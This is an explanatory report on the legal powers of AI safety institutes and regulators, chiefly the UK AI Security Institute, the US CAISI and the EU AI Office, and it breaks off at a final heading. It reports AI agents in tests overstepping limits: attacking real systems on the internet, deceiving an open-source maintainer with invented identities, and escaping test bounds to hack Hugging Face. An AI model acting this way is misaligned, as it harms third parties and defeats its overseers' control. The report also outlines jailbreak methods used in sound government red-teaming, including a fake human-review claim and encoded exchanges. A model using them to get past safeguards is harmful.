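# Legal powers of AI safety institutes and AI regulators

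## What safety institutes and regulators are, and the kinds of legal power they can hold

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI models but cannot give binding orders to the companies that build them. A law authorizes an AI regulator to give such orders. The best-known institutes are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The leading example of a regulator is the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the makers of large AI models under the EU's AI Act. South Korea and Japan each have both a safety institute and a national AI law.

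The difference matters most when someone discovers that a model is dangerous. An institute can tell the developer, brief ministers, and publish its findings if its superiors allow it. Institutes lack the power to make the company change the model or take it offline, and other parts of the state may or may not have that power.

### What developers know, and how a government finds out

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, learn what a model can do much earlier than outsiders. They have the training data, records of the training run and of attacks that got past the safeguards, scores on tests for dangerous abilities, and logs of what the model did when employees first used it for work. A government starts with none of this information. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), the British institute's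 founding paper, reported that most evaluations of the leading systems took place inside the top companies, and that neither governments nor other outsiders could verify the results. It attributed the wider "insight gaps" to technical complexity, competitive pressure, legal issues and safety concerns.

Governments know more than companies in one field, national security. Some tests there require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have, according to the same paper. A company can see that its model answers questions about nerve agents in detail, but may not be able to judge how much the answers would help someone trying to make one.

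What a government learns about AI also goes out of date quickly. *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the UK minister for AI, cited AISI's tests of the length of hacking and cyber-defence tasks that leading models can reliably finish. From late 2024 that length doubled every five months, or grew roughly fivefold a year, and the newest models were well ahead of the trend.

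Officials can learn of a danger from the developer, which may report it voluntarily or because a law requires it. They may also find it in their own tests. An employee may act as a whistleblower and tell the authorities without the employer's knowledge. A third party may notice the problem, such as a university researcher, a security firm, a business customer or another country's institute. Or a victim may complain after the model causes an incident.

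Several of these routes were in use in the summer of 2026. Narayan told Parliament about incidents reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by using software tools) took consequential actions their operators had not intended. The operators had typically set a task, described the environment or laid down some rules, then left the agent to work for hours or days with little or no further human involvement. OpenAI and Anthropic were the developers, so Parliament's information about their cases came largely from what they had chosen to disclose.

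Testing by the government reduces that dependence but doesn't remove it, because developers control access to most leading models. Models that anyone can download are an exception, because nobody needs the developer's permission to run them. For example, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US centre's page under a name it adopted in 2026, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released for download on 16 June 2026.

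### The ladder of powers

Once officials hear of a danger, their options range from waiting for more information to punishing the company. Regulators of medicines, cars and aircraft have used all of these options for decades.

1. Receive information: officials take in whatever others choose to send. Britain's medicines regulator runs the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and doctors report suspected side effects.
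2. Ask for information: officials make a request, and the company may refuse. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invites airlines to share flight-recorder data from routine flights under a voluntary programme.
3. Compel information: the law penalises silence or a false answer. A company that sells a medicine in the EU must report a serious suspected side effect within 15 days of learning of it.
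4. Test the product, here the model: officials or their contractors examine it themselves. The US car-safety agency runs cars with dummies inside them into walls, a practice that ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasted with the voluntary arrangements for AI.
5. Order changes: the product stays in use, but someone must fix it. An FAA airworthiness directive can require airlines to replace a faulty part by a set date.
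6. Restrict or halt: the authority limits who may use the product, or takes it out of use altogether. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after two crashes.
7. Punish: the authority fines or prosecutes a company that broke the rules. Southwest Airlines agreed in 2009 to pay the FAA $7.5 million for flying aircraft that had missed inspections for fuselage cracks.

A body can hold one of these powers without holding those lower on the ladder. The AI Security Institute says its work includes testing leading systems before their public release, but it cannot require a company to hand over a model or even a document. A higher power also does not always make a lower one unnecessary. A company that can afford a fine can pay it and keep its model online unless the law also lets someone order it to stop.

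For AI, the most drastic of these measures is a halt order, a binding government order to stop releasing, offering or running a model. Officials issue one after finding a reason to act, and they usually have to justify it. Medicines law mostly puts the burden on the company instead. Nobody may sell a new drug until the authority has approved it, so the drug stays off the market if the authority does nothing. Pre-release review of AI models, meaning government testing before the public can use them, resembles drug approval but has the same force only where a law forbids release without a favourable result. Otherwise, the company can release the model whatever the findings.

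### What a statute adds

A legislature can create a body by passing a statute, which usually also lists the body's duties and powers. A minister or president can also create one by decision, within an existing department and using that department's budget. AISI and CAISI were both created the second way. CAISI still lacks formal authorisation from Congress, as FedScoop noted in an article about a draft bill that would provide it.

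Because CAISI was created by executive decision, the administration could make changes to it in 2026 without a vote in Congress. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. By November the centre had no permanent leader and its officials were reporting informally to a White House office. ABC News found critics who feared that the centre might soften its findings to suit the technology industry, and others who thought that closeness to the president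 could bring it prominence and money. A body created by statute can be abolished only by another statute, though it can still suffer from bad appointments or too small a budget.

A statute can also impose obligations on companies. In countries such as the United Kingdom and the United States, the executive needs legal authority to force a private person or firm to do anything, and that authority normally comes from the legislature. English judges held in the Case of Proclamations in 1610 that the king could not create a new offence by proclamation. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

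An executive order, on its own, is therefore an instruction to the president's officials. The AI order that President Trump signed in June 2026 encourages developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release, but developers are free to refuse. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

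Ministers and presidents already hold broad powers under laws passed for other purposes, and they can sometimes use these against an AI company. In 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI belongs to that department and seems to have run tests days before the models went offline, yet Transformer concluded that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. CAISI's staff understood the models best but had no power over them, and no law requires anyone in the federal government or at the companies to heed the centre's findings.

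A law can make a safety institute permanent without giving it power over companies. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to put CAISI into law. In Transformer's reading, the bill would let the centre keep doing roughly what it already did, with more stability and a little more money. CAISI would be harder to abolish, but developers would be as free to ignore it as before.

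An institute without legal powers can still have influence if it persuades someone who has them. Transformer credits AISI with more influence across government than CAISI, because it feeds its findings into regulatory work and cooperates with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research group, was more critical in July 2026. It found AISI technically excellent but reliant on companies' cooperation and disconnected from regulatory action, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It called for a dedicated regulator able to compel access for testing, set conditions for release and intervene when harms appear. The two judgements are compatible, because an institute's advice can be influential within government and still need someone with the authority to act on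 it.

### How the institutes began, and the route the EU took

Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the British AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a letter to a House of Lords committee (Donelan, 2023). The institute opened on 2 November, as the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park ended, and made an existing team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, permanent (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*). According to its founding paper, the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and would not be responsible for decisions to release one. The department hoped the institute's tests would act as an early warning system.

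The American institute dates from the same summit. Vice-President Kamala Harris announced it on 1 November 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit*. The Commerce Department set it up within NIST to support the tasks that President Biden's executive order on AI had given the department. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the institute continued to exist.

Both bodies changed their names within a few months of each other. On 14 February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name was meant to reflect a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the institute would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Kyle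 said the institute's work would not change.

The American renaming was more openly political. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become CAISI, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists tasks for the centre, including voluntary agreements with developers, tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and resistance to "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. By October 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its list of tasks stayed almost word for word the same, with "SI" in place of "AI", and its agreements with developers stayed voluntary. The titles of its published assessments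 still use the older abbreviation. None of the three renamings, British or American, gave either body the power to issue binding orders.

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and go into many different products. Extra duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable of these models. Most of the duties begin when a provider first makes a model available in the EU, which the Act calls placing it on the market.

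The Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024, much as the British and American executives had created their institutes, but the Office's strength comes mainly from the Act. Until 2 August 2026 it could only engage informally with providers; from that date the Act lets it compel them (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Its powers range from demanding documents to imposing fines and, at the extreme, withdrawing a model from the market. The statutory route was slow, since the Commission had proposed the Act in April 2021, more than five years before the Office could enforce it against model providers.

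### Open-weight models and internal deployment

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are available for anyone to download and run. A government can order the developer to stop distributing the model, but that order does not apply to copies people have already downloaded.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model within the company, before or without a public release. Outsiders have little chance of noticing a problem at this stage, and a law whose duties begin with release or sale may not yet apply.

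## How the US and UK institutes gain access to models by agreement

AISI and CAISI usually use a memorandum of understanding to get a developer's consent to test a model. The memorandum is a written statement of what each party intends to do for the other. Courts do not normally enforce it, and either side can stop cooperating without breaking the law.

### The agreements

The US institute signed its first two memoranda, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from each company before and after their public release. It planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding.

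The Trump administration kept the arrangement and expanded it. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. CAISI had also renegotiated its older partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that a spokesperson had confirmed the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased state-of-the-art models. Transformer reported that in the same month the Commerce Department removed the part of its website describing the three new agreements and gave no explanation.

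Neither NIST announcement mentions a minimum number of days for testing, or any consequence for a developer that hands a model over late.

AISI also relies on what ministers call voluntary collaboration. By October 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, some before release and some after, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence: Testing* (2025). The British government's agreements with developers can also go beyond testing. In February 2025 it signed a memorandum with Anthropic on exploring the opportunities of AI, according to *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, which reviews the former prime minister's job at the company.

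### One evaluation from start to finish

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives the fullest public account of a single evaluation, from the developer's side. In May 2025 AISI began red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, which involved attacking them to find weaknesses. The safeguards were for ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and the model GPT-5, both then in preparation.

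OpenAI gave the testers much more access than customers get. They had prototypes of the safeguards and "helpful-only" versions of the models, which had certain guardrails removed. They could read OpenAI's internal guidance on biological misuse and the chain of thought (the written-out reasoning) of the models that monitor conversations for signs of danger. OpenAI turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts, and selectively disabled some defences so that AISI could test the others separately. This access made testing faster, but some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder to find for an outside attacker, who would have had none of this help.

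AISI's own specialists in attacking AI systems and in biosecurity ran the tests. They looked for universal jailbreaks, methods of getting past a model's safeguards that work for many harmful requests. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and AISI attacked again. The two teams met about once a week through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. In response, OpenAI corrected product settings that had let malicious material in or out without triggering moderation, changed how it enforced some policies, and further trained some of the classifiers that flag harmful content. By the end, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Developing a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably ban the attacker before they finished.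 The source for this favourable assessment is OpenAI's own post, though it also describes specific failures.

OpenAI did not need AISI's approval to release either product, and it released both while the testing was under way. It described the work as a continuing collaboration not tied to any one launch.

CAISI worked with OpenAI that summer on a different problem, whether an outsider could hijack ChatGPT Agent. Early access to the product helped CAISI understand the design, but it carried out its attacks on the released version. It found two flaws that it first judged useless to an attacker because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent itself, and the combined attack worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where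 the user had logged in. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

### Who sees the results

The developer normally receives the test results first. In the United States, evaluators from other agencies may also take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and NIST says developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards.

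The public sees less, and what it sees has varied with the government in power. In December 2024 the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarized the findings in each area and linked to a detailed technical report. CAISI could not have released such a report after the publication ban of June 2026. Developers sometimes disclose findings in the technical documents they publish with new models. According to Transformer, the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times CAISI's.

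AISI publishes more, but the British government does not disclose which developers cooperate. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the minister's reply that the government did not give "a running commentary" on the models under test. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often developers have given late access or none.

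### What happens when a finding is alarming

Some findings have led developers to rebuild their safeguards. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both institutes tested its Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with its models for attempts to get round the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early classifiers let harmful requests through if the text included a false claim that a human had already reviewed it, a weakness Anthropic then patched. The government testers also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges in a form the classifiers missed. Patching that one attack would have left similar attacks possible, so Anthropic restructured the whole safeguard system. Anthropic did not report that the redesign delayed a release, or say which institute had found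 the problem.

A more alarming result came in July 2026 from one of AISI's own tests. The institute had set AI agents a capture-the-flag exercise, in which they had to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, disclosed that in 10 of 122 runs agents had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

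Nine of those ten runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that one agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. The result therefore shows what the model could do without those safeguards, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary customer would meet such behaviour.

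AISI stopped the test, investigated it and published the results. It later stopped allowing internet access by default in cyber tests. Anthropic voluntarily paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. In October, Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of the model's behaviour on the same day.

### CAISI's legal basis and the bill to codify it

CAISI relies on NIST's legal authority. NIST's founding statute lets it do research and enter into contracts and cooperative agreements, which is enough to support a memorandum with a developer. Congress added Section 22A to the statute in the defence authorisation act for 2021. The section gives NIST a role in AI standards, guidelines and measurement, and required it to write a voluntary framework for companies to manage AI risks. None of these provisions lets NIST subpoena a developer's records, fine a developer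 or order one to halt a model.

NIST has stronger powers when it investigates building failures. The National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, passed after the collapse of the World Trade Center, allows NIST's investigation teams to enter sites and NIST to subpoena witnesses and evidence. CAISI has no comparable power over an AI developer that declines to answer its questions.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a draft House Science Committee bill to put CAISI into law, would require the centre's director to set up a process for voluntary agreements and to evaluate models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The director could decide whether to publish an evaluation and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The draft expressly withholds "any regulatory, rulemaking,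 or enforcement authority". It would authorise $20 million a year, and the section would expire after five years. Transformer put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million and reported that a House rule on spending had blocked attempts to raise the authorised amount above $20 million.

One provision of the bill would give developers a reason to be candid, but could make it harder for other officials to act on a danger. If a developer gave the centre information under the bill, the centre could not publish it without the developer's consent, and no federal, state, local or tribal government could use it to regulate the developer's related activities. On a plain reading, if a developer gave the centre records showing that its model could help someone make a nerve agent, the Commerce Department could not rely on those records to restrict the model and would have to get the evidence another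 way. The draft is less clear about whether this protection covers the results of the centre's own tests, which the centre produces itself but only with access that the developer provides.

The draft also allows the commerce secretary to study whether the centre should move elsewhere in the department or become a separate agency. The study would include recommendations on "any additional authority the Center should have", and the secretary would have to send it to committees in both houses within 30 days. But the draft uses the word "may", so a secretary who preferred a weak centre could choose not to do the study. Other bills before Congress go further and would let a regulator block a model.

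### When access stopped in September 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving AISI access. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), which cited the Financial Times. The company had given access to similar organisations in the United States. The Cabinet Office responded that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", but people familiar with the matter described concern in Whitehall and at the institute, Ticong reported.

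Anthropic's explanation was that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access quickly. At first this was puzzling, because AISI had tested Mythos 5 even though that model was also restricted to selected US organisations. Mythos 5.1 was also released only four weeks after AISI published its incident report, which made it easy to suspect that Anthropic was avoiding further scrutiny from AISI.

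Later reporting pointed to the US government instead. Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior administration official said the request was made "because they're American companies" and was meant to secure US systems before partners received the models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* noted that Executive Order 14409, the June order on voluntary pre-release access, also offers US officials a preview before any other "trusted partner".

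The request seems to have affected several launches. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and AISI reportedly would not get to test these either (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Neither company gave a public explanation. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was further behind than AISI. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* noted that ENISA began testing Mythos 5 that month after long negotiations and had no access to 5.1. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, called any UK strategy that relied on AISI for more than another two years "unserious".

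The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had then reversed its request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) took this to mean that American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. They could still refuse. AISI had lost the chance to test at least one model while its developer could still change the safeguards before launch, and it had no legal way to object.

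### Why companies cooperate, and whether a costly finding would change that

Developers have practical reasons to give the institutes access to their models. Anthropic values governments' knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and how attackers operate, some of which is classified and so not available elsewhere. A company can also point to an outside examination when customers or politicians ask whether its model is safe, and OpenAI said that such work "builds accountability and trust". Developers that sell to governments also have a reason to stay on good terms with them. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

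Voluntary testing may also help companies to avoid stricter or more varied laws. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) observed that the 2024 memoranda came amid a growing push for regulation, including a controversial California bill. SC Magazine reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, welcomed his company's agreement, saying it was important that testing "happens at the national level". OpenAI has since argued for a single national safety regime in which a stronger CAISI would lead the testing of the most advanced systems.

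Most of these reasons hold when a finding leads to an easy fix. OpenAI lost little by fixing ChatGPT Agent in a day, and even Anthropic's redesign of its classifiers made its product easier to defend. The reasons might not hold if testers found a problem that no safeguard could fix before launch, because the company could lose customers to a rival by delaying. Once it had read the report, the company would already have benefited from the government's expertise, and it could then dispute the result, release a restricted version or launch as planned.

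A developer's reputation would suffer only if people learned of the warning. That risk is low in the United States while the administration keeps CAISI's assessments private, and somewhat higher in Britain, where AISI published an account of an embarrassing incident within a week. Government contracts could matter more, but other departments award them and would have to be willing to use them as pressure. An institute that confronts a developer also risks losing access to the next model, because the developer decides whether to grant it. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

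None of these published accounts describes a developer cancelling or postponing a launch because of an institute's finding. This is weak evidence about what would happen, since much of the testing is confidential and a company might delay a model without announcing it. Events in September 2026 are better evidence of how strong the agreements are. Anthropic had worked with AISI for more than a year and praised its contribution, but it appears to have complied when the White House asked it to hold a model back. That request wasn't a binding order either, but it came from a government that had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, and AISI could not threaten anything similar.

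Three days after the Mythos 5.1 launch, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about another incident, in which OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering new statutory requirements.

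## What British ministers could do after a warning from the AI Security Institute

In January 2026 an MP asked what the government could do to delay or prohibit the release of a frontier model if AISI found a serious risk that the model would help people develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, named no power to stop a release in his written answer, which is recorded on Parallel Parliament. He cited the Procurement Act 2023, which can keep risky suppliers out of public-sector work, and unspecified laws on chemical and biological incidents. A procurement ban would stop a ministry from buying the model but leave everyone else free to use it.

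In June, a peer told the House of Lords that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 before their launch. The peer said that some of these could let a user extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister replied that the government had worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on protecting themselves, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a site that republishes parliamentary debates.

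Ministers can always give advice. To do more, they need a statute that covers the situation. Suppose AISI warns that a model due out next week would give real help to someone making a nerve agent, but the model's American developer refuses to delay the release.

### Export controls and investment screening

The Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers restrict exports of goods and transfers of technology, including information contained in software, for purposes such as protecting national security. The United States used its own export law against Anthropic in June 2026. The British Act would be much less useful against a model launched from American servers, because the service enters Britain rather than leaving it.

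The Act would matter more if a developer in Britain, such as London-based Google DeepMind, were about to send a model's weights abroad. *Owning the Code, Losing Control* (Azman, 2025) points out that someone can own an algorithm with potential military uses and still lose the freedom to use, license or sell it. But an export order would mainly restrict the transfer abroad, not use within Britain. Under section 8, an order also cannot stop someone from making information generally available unless the interference is necessary, and no greater than necessary. The developer of an open-weight model would probably rely on that section in court.

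The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers examine, block or unwind deals in which someone gains control of a company or an asset. Assets include software and algorithms, and the Act can cover foreign assets with a sufficient link to the UK. In July 2022 the business secretary used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company.

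Ministers could probably block a deal to transfer a dangerous model's weights to a particular buyer. An ordinary launch involves no such deal, because customers send requests to the model without gaining control over it. A business that downloads an open-weight model arguably acquires a right to use an asset, but ministers would have to act against each downloader separately.

### Emergency regulations

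Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 comes closest to a general power to halt a model. It allows the King in Council, or a senior minister if there is no time for an Order in Council, to make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could, including prohibiting activities and confiscating property. In principle, the regulations could require a British data centre to switch a model off, or internet providers to block access to it.

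The Act allows emergency regulations only if an emergency has happened, is happening or is about to happen. It defines an emergency as a situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the UK's security. The need for the regulations must also be urgent, existing laws must be too slow or too weak to meet it, and the regulations must be proportionate.

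The nerve-agent warning would easily meet some of these conditions, but "about to happen" would be harder to prove. AISI's finding would show that the model could help an attacker, but not necessarily that any attacker was ready to use it. Government lawyers could argue that the launch itself threatens loss of life, though a court might disagree. The case would be much easier to make if the model were already disrupting hospitals or power supplies, which the Act lists among the relevant harms.

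Emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them, although ministers can make new ones. The longest prison sentence for breaking the regulations is three months. Ministers did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, so no court has tested how far they extend.

### Ofcom and the chatbot powers

Ofcom, the communications regulator, has more practical powers under the Online Safety Act 2023. It can demand information from online services and fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a service. It can use these powers against foreign companies whose services have enough of a link to the UK.

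But the Act deals with illegal content and content that harms children, on services where users share material with each other, on search services and on pornography sites. It covers a chatbot built into a social network, but may not cover a standalone chatbot that only writes text for the person using it.

Ministers have taken a power to close that gap. According to Narayan in Westminster Brief on 20 May 2026, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government bring unregulated chatbots within its requirements on illegal content. Ministers would first have to use the power, and even then it would be poorly suited to the nerve-agent case. The instructions might count as illegal content, for example under terrorism law, but the developer could respond by filtering those answers and keeping the model online. If AISI's testers had shown that users could easily get round the filters, Ofcom would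 have good reason to investigate after the launch, but it would have no power to delay the launch to do so.

### Directions under the cyber security bill

A cyber security bill that would let ministers give orders about an AI product was still before the Lords in late October 2026. The government had introduced it in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill is meant to protect essential services such as health, energy and drinking water, and it would extend the existing rules to data centres.

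Clause 43 would let a minister give directions to a regulated organisation when a threat to its computer systems creates a risk to national security. Government amendments tabled in the Lords, set out in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would add "vendor-related directions", which deal with risks from a supplier's products. A minister could order an organisation that provides an essential service to stop using, remove or disable a product from a supplier anywhere in the world. The minister would normally have to consult the organisation and the supplier first, but could skip this on national security grounds. The minister could also require them to keep the direction secret.

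The minister would also have to name the organisation, or the type of organisation, in regulations that both Houses approve. In urgent cases the regulations could take effect at once, but would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them.

After an AISI warning, a minister could order a power company or a bank to stop using the model. The order would bind only that customer, so the developer could still sell the model to everyone else. The order would also have to address a risk arising from the organisation's own use of the product in connection with its computer systems. A minister could issue such an order if the model might hack the power company's network, but not in the nerve-agent case, where the danger comes from a stranger using the model at home.

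Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, wanted the bill to include a power to switch AI systems off, and had support from Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru members. *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026) would have let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system used or deployed by one, in an emergency. The AI system had to have caused or contributed to a compromise of important computer systems, with a reasonable likelihood of catastrophe. Data centres would have had to install the equipment needed to obey and practise using it. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days, and operators could have gone to the High Court for relief.

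In the Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones took up a similar idea, which *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September. He called it a "vital safety net" against a runaway system and also proposed giving AISI powers of inspection and enforcement. Both shutdown proposals were designed for an emergency in which an AI system is already doing damage, so they would have been of little use to a minister who received a test report a week before launch.

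The government added an AI clause of its own on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* said the clause was meant to establish how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in the critical opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read it much more broadly. On Smith's reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems or make the companies test them, and impose sanctions if they refused. A developer might be covered because an energy company or data centre used its model, which would make the developer a critical supplier. Smith complained that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine the clause. A duty to submit to testing would end AISI's dependence on developers' consent, but only for the models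 the duty covered.

### The AI bill that Labour promised

In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. The government said in the King's Speech that July that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said a bill would make the developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers.

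By the following summer, ministers had stopped repeating the promise. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems "at the point of use". When a member of the Lords asked three months later about binding regulatory functions for the institute, Lloyd of Effra (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, gave much the same answer, pointing to data protection, competition and equality law. Neither minister said the government had dropped the bill.

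In the Commons on 20 May 2026, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked where the AI bill was. Narayan replied that the government had delivered 75% of its AI Opportunities Action Plan, mainly a plan for economic growth. In the same exchange, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's pre-release analysis had not prevented the Grok chatbot from producing more than three million sexualised images, and asked whether the voluntary approach needed a review.

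The government's tone changed in the autumn, after the summer's incidents with AI agents. On 4 September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. The nerve-agent case needs a power of that kind. But *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), which set out the government's plans for Parliament on 12 October, covered the reporting of incidents and near misses, plans for responding to rogue AI agents, and stronger cyber defences, but not a power to restrict access. Four days earlier, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) had reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

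In a speech on the same day as the statement, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also quotes him telling developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." No statute required developers to comply with this request.

### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

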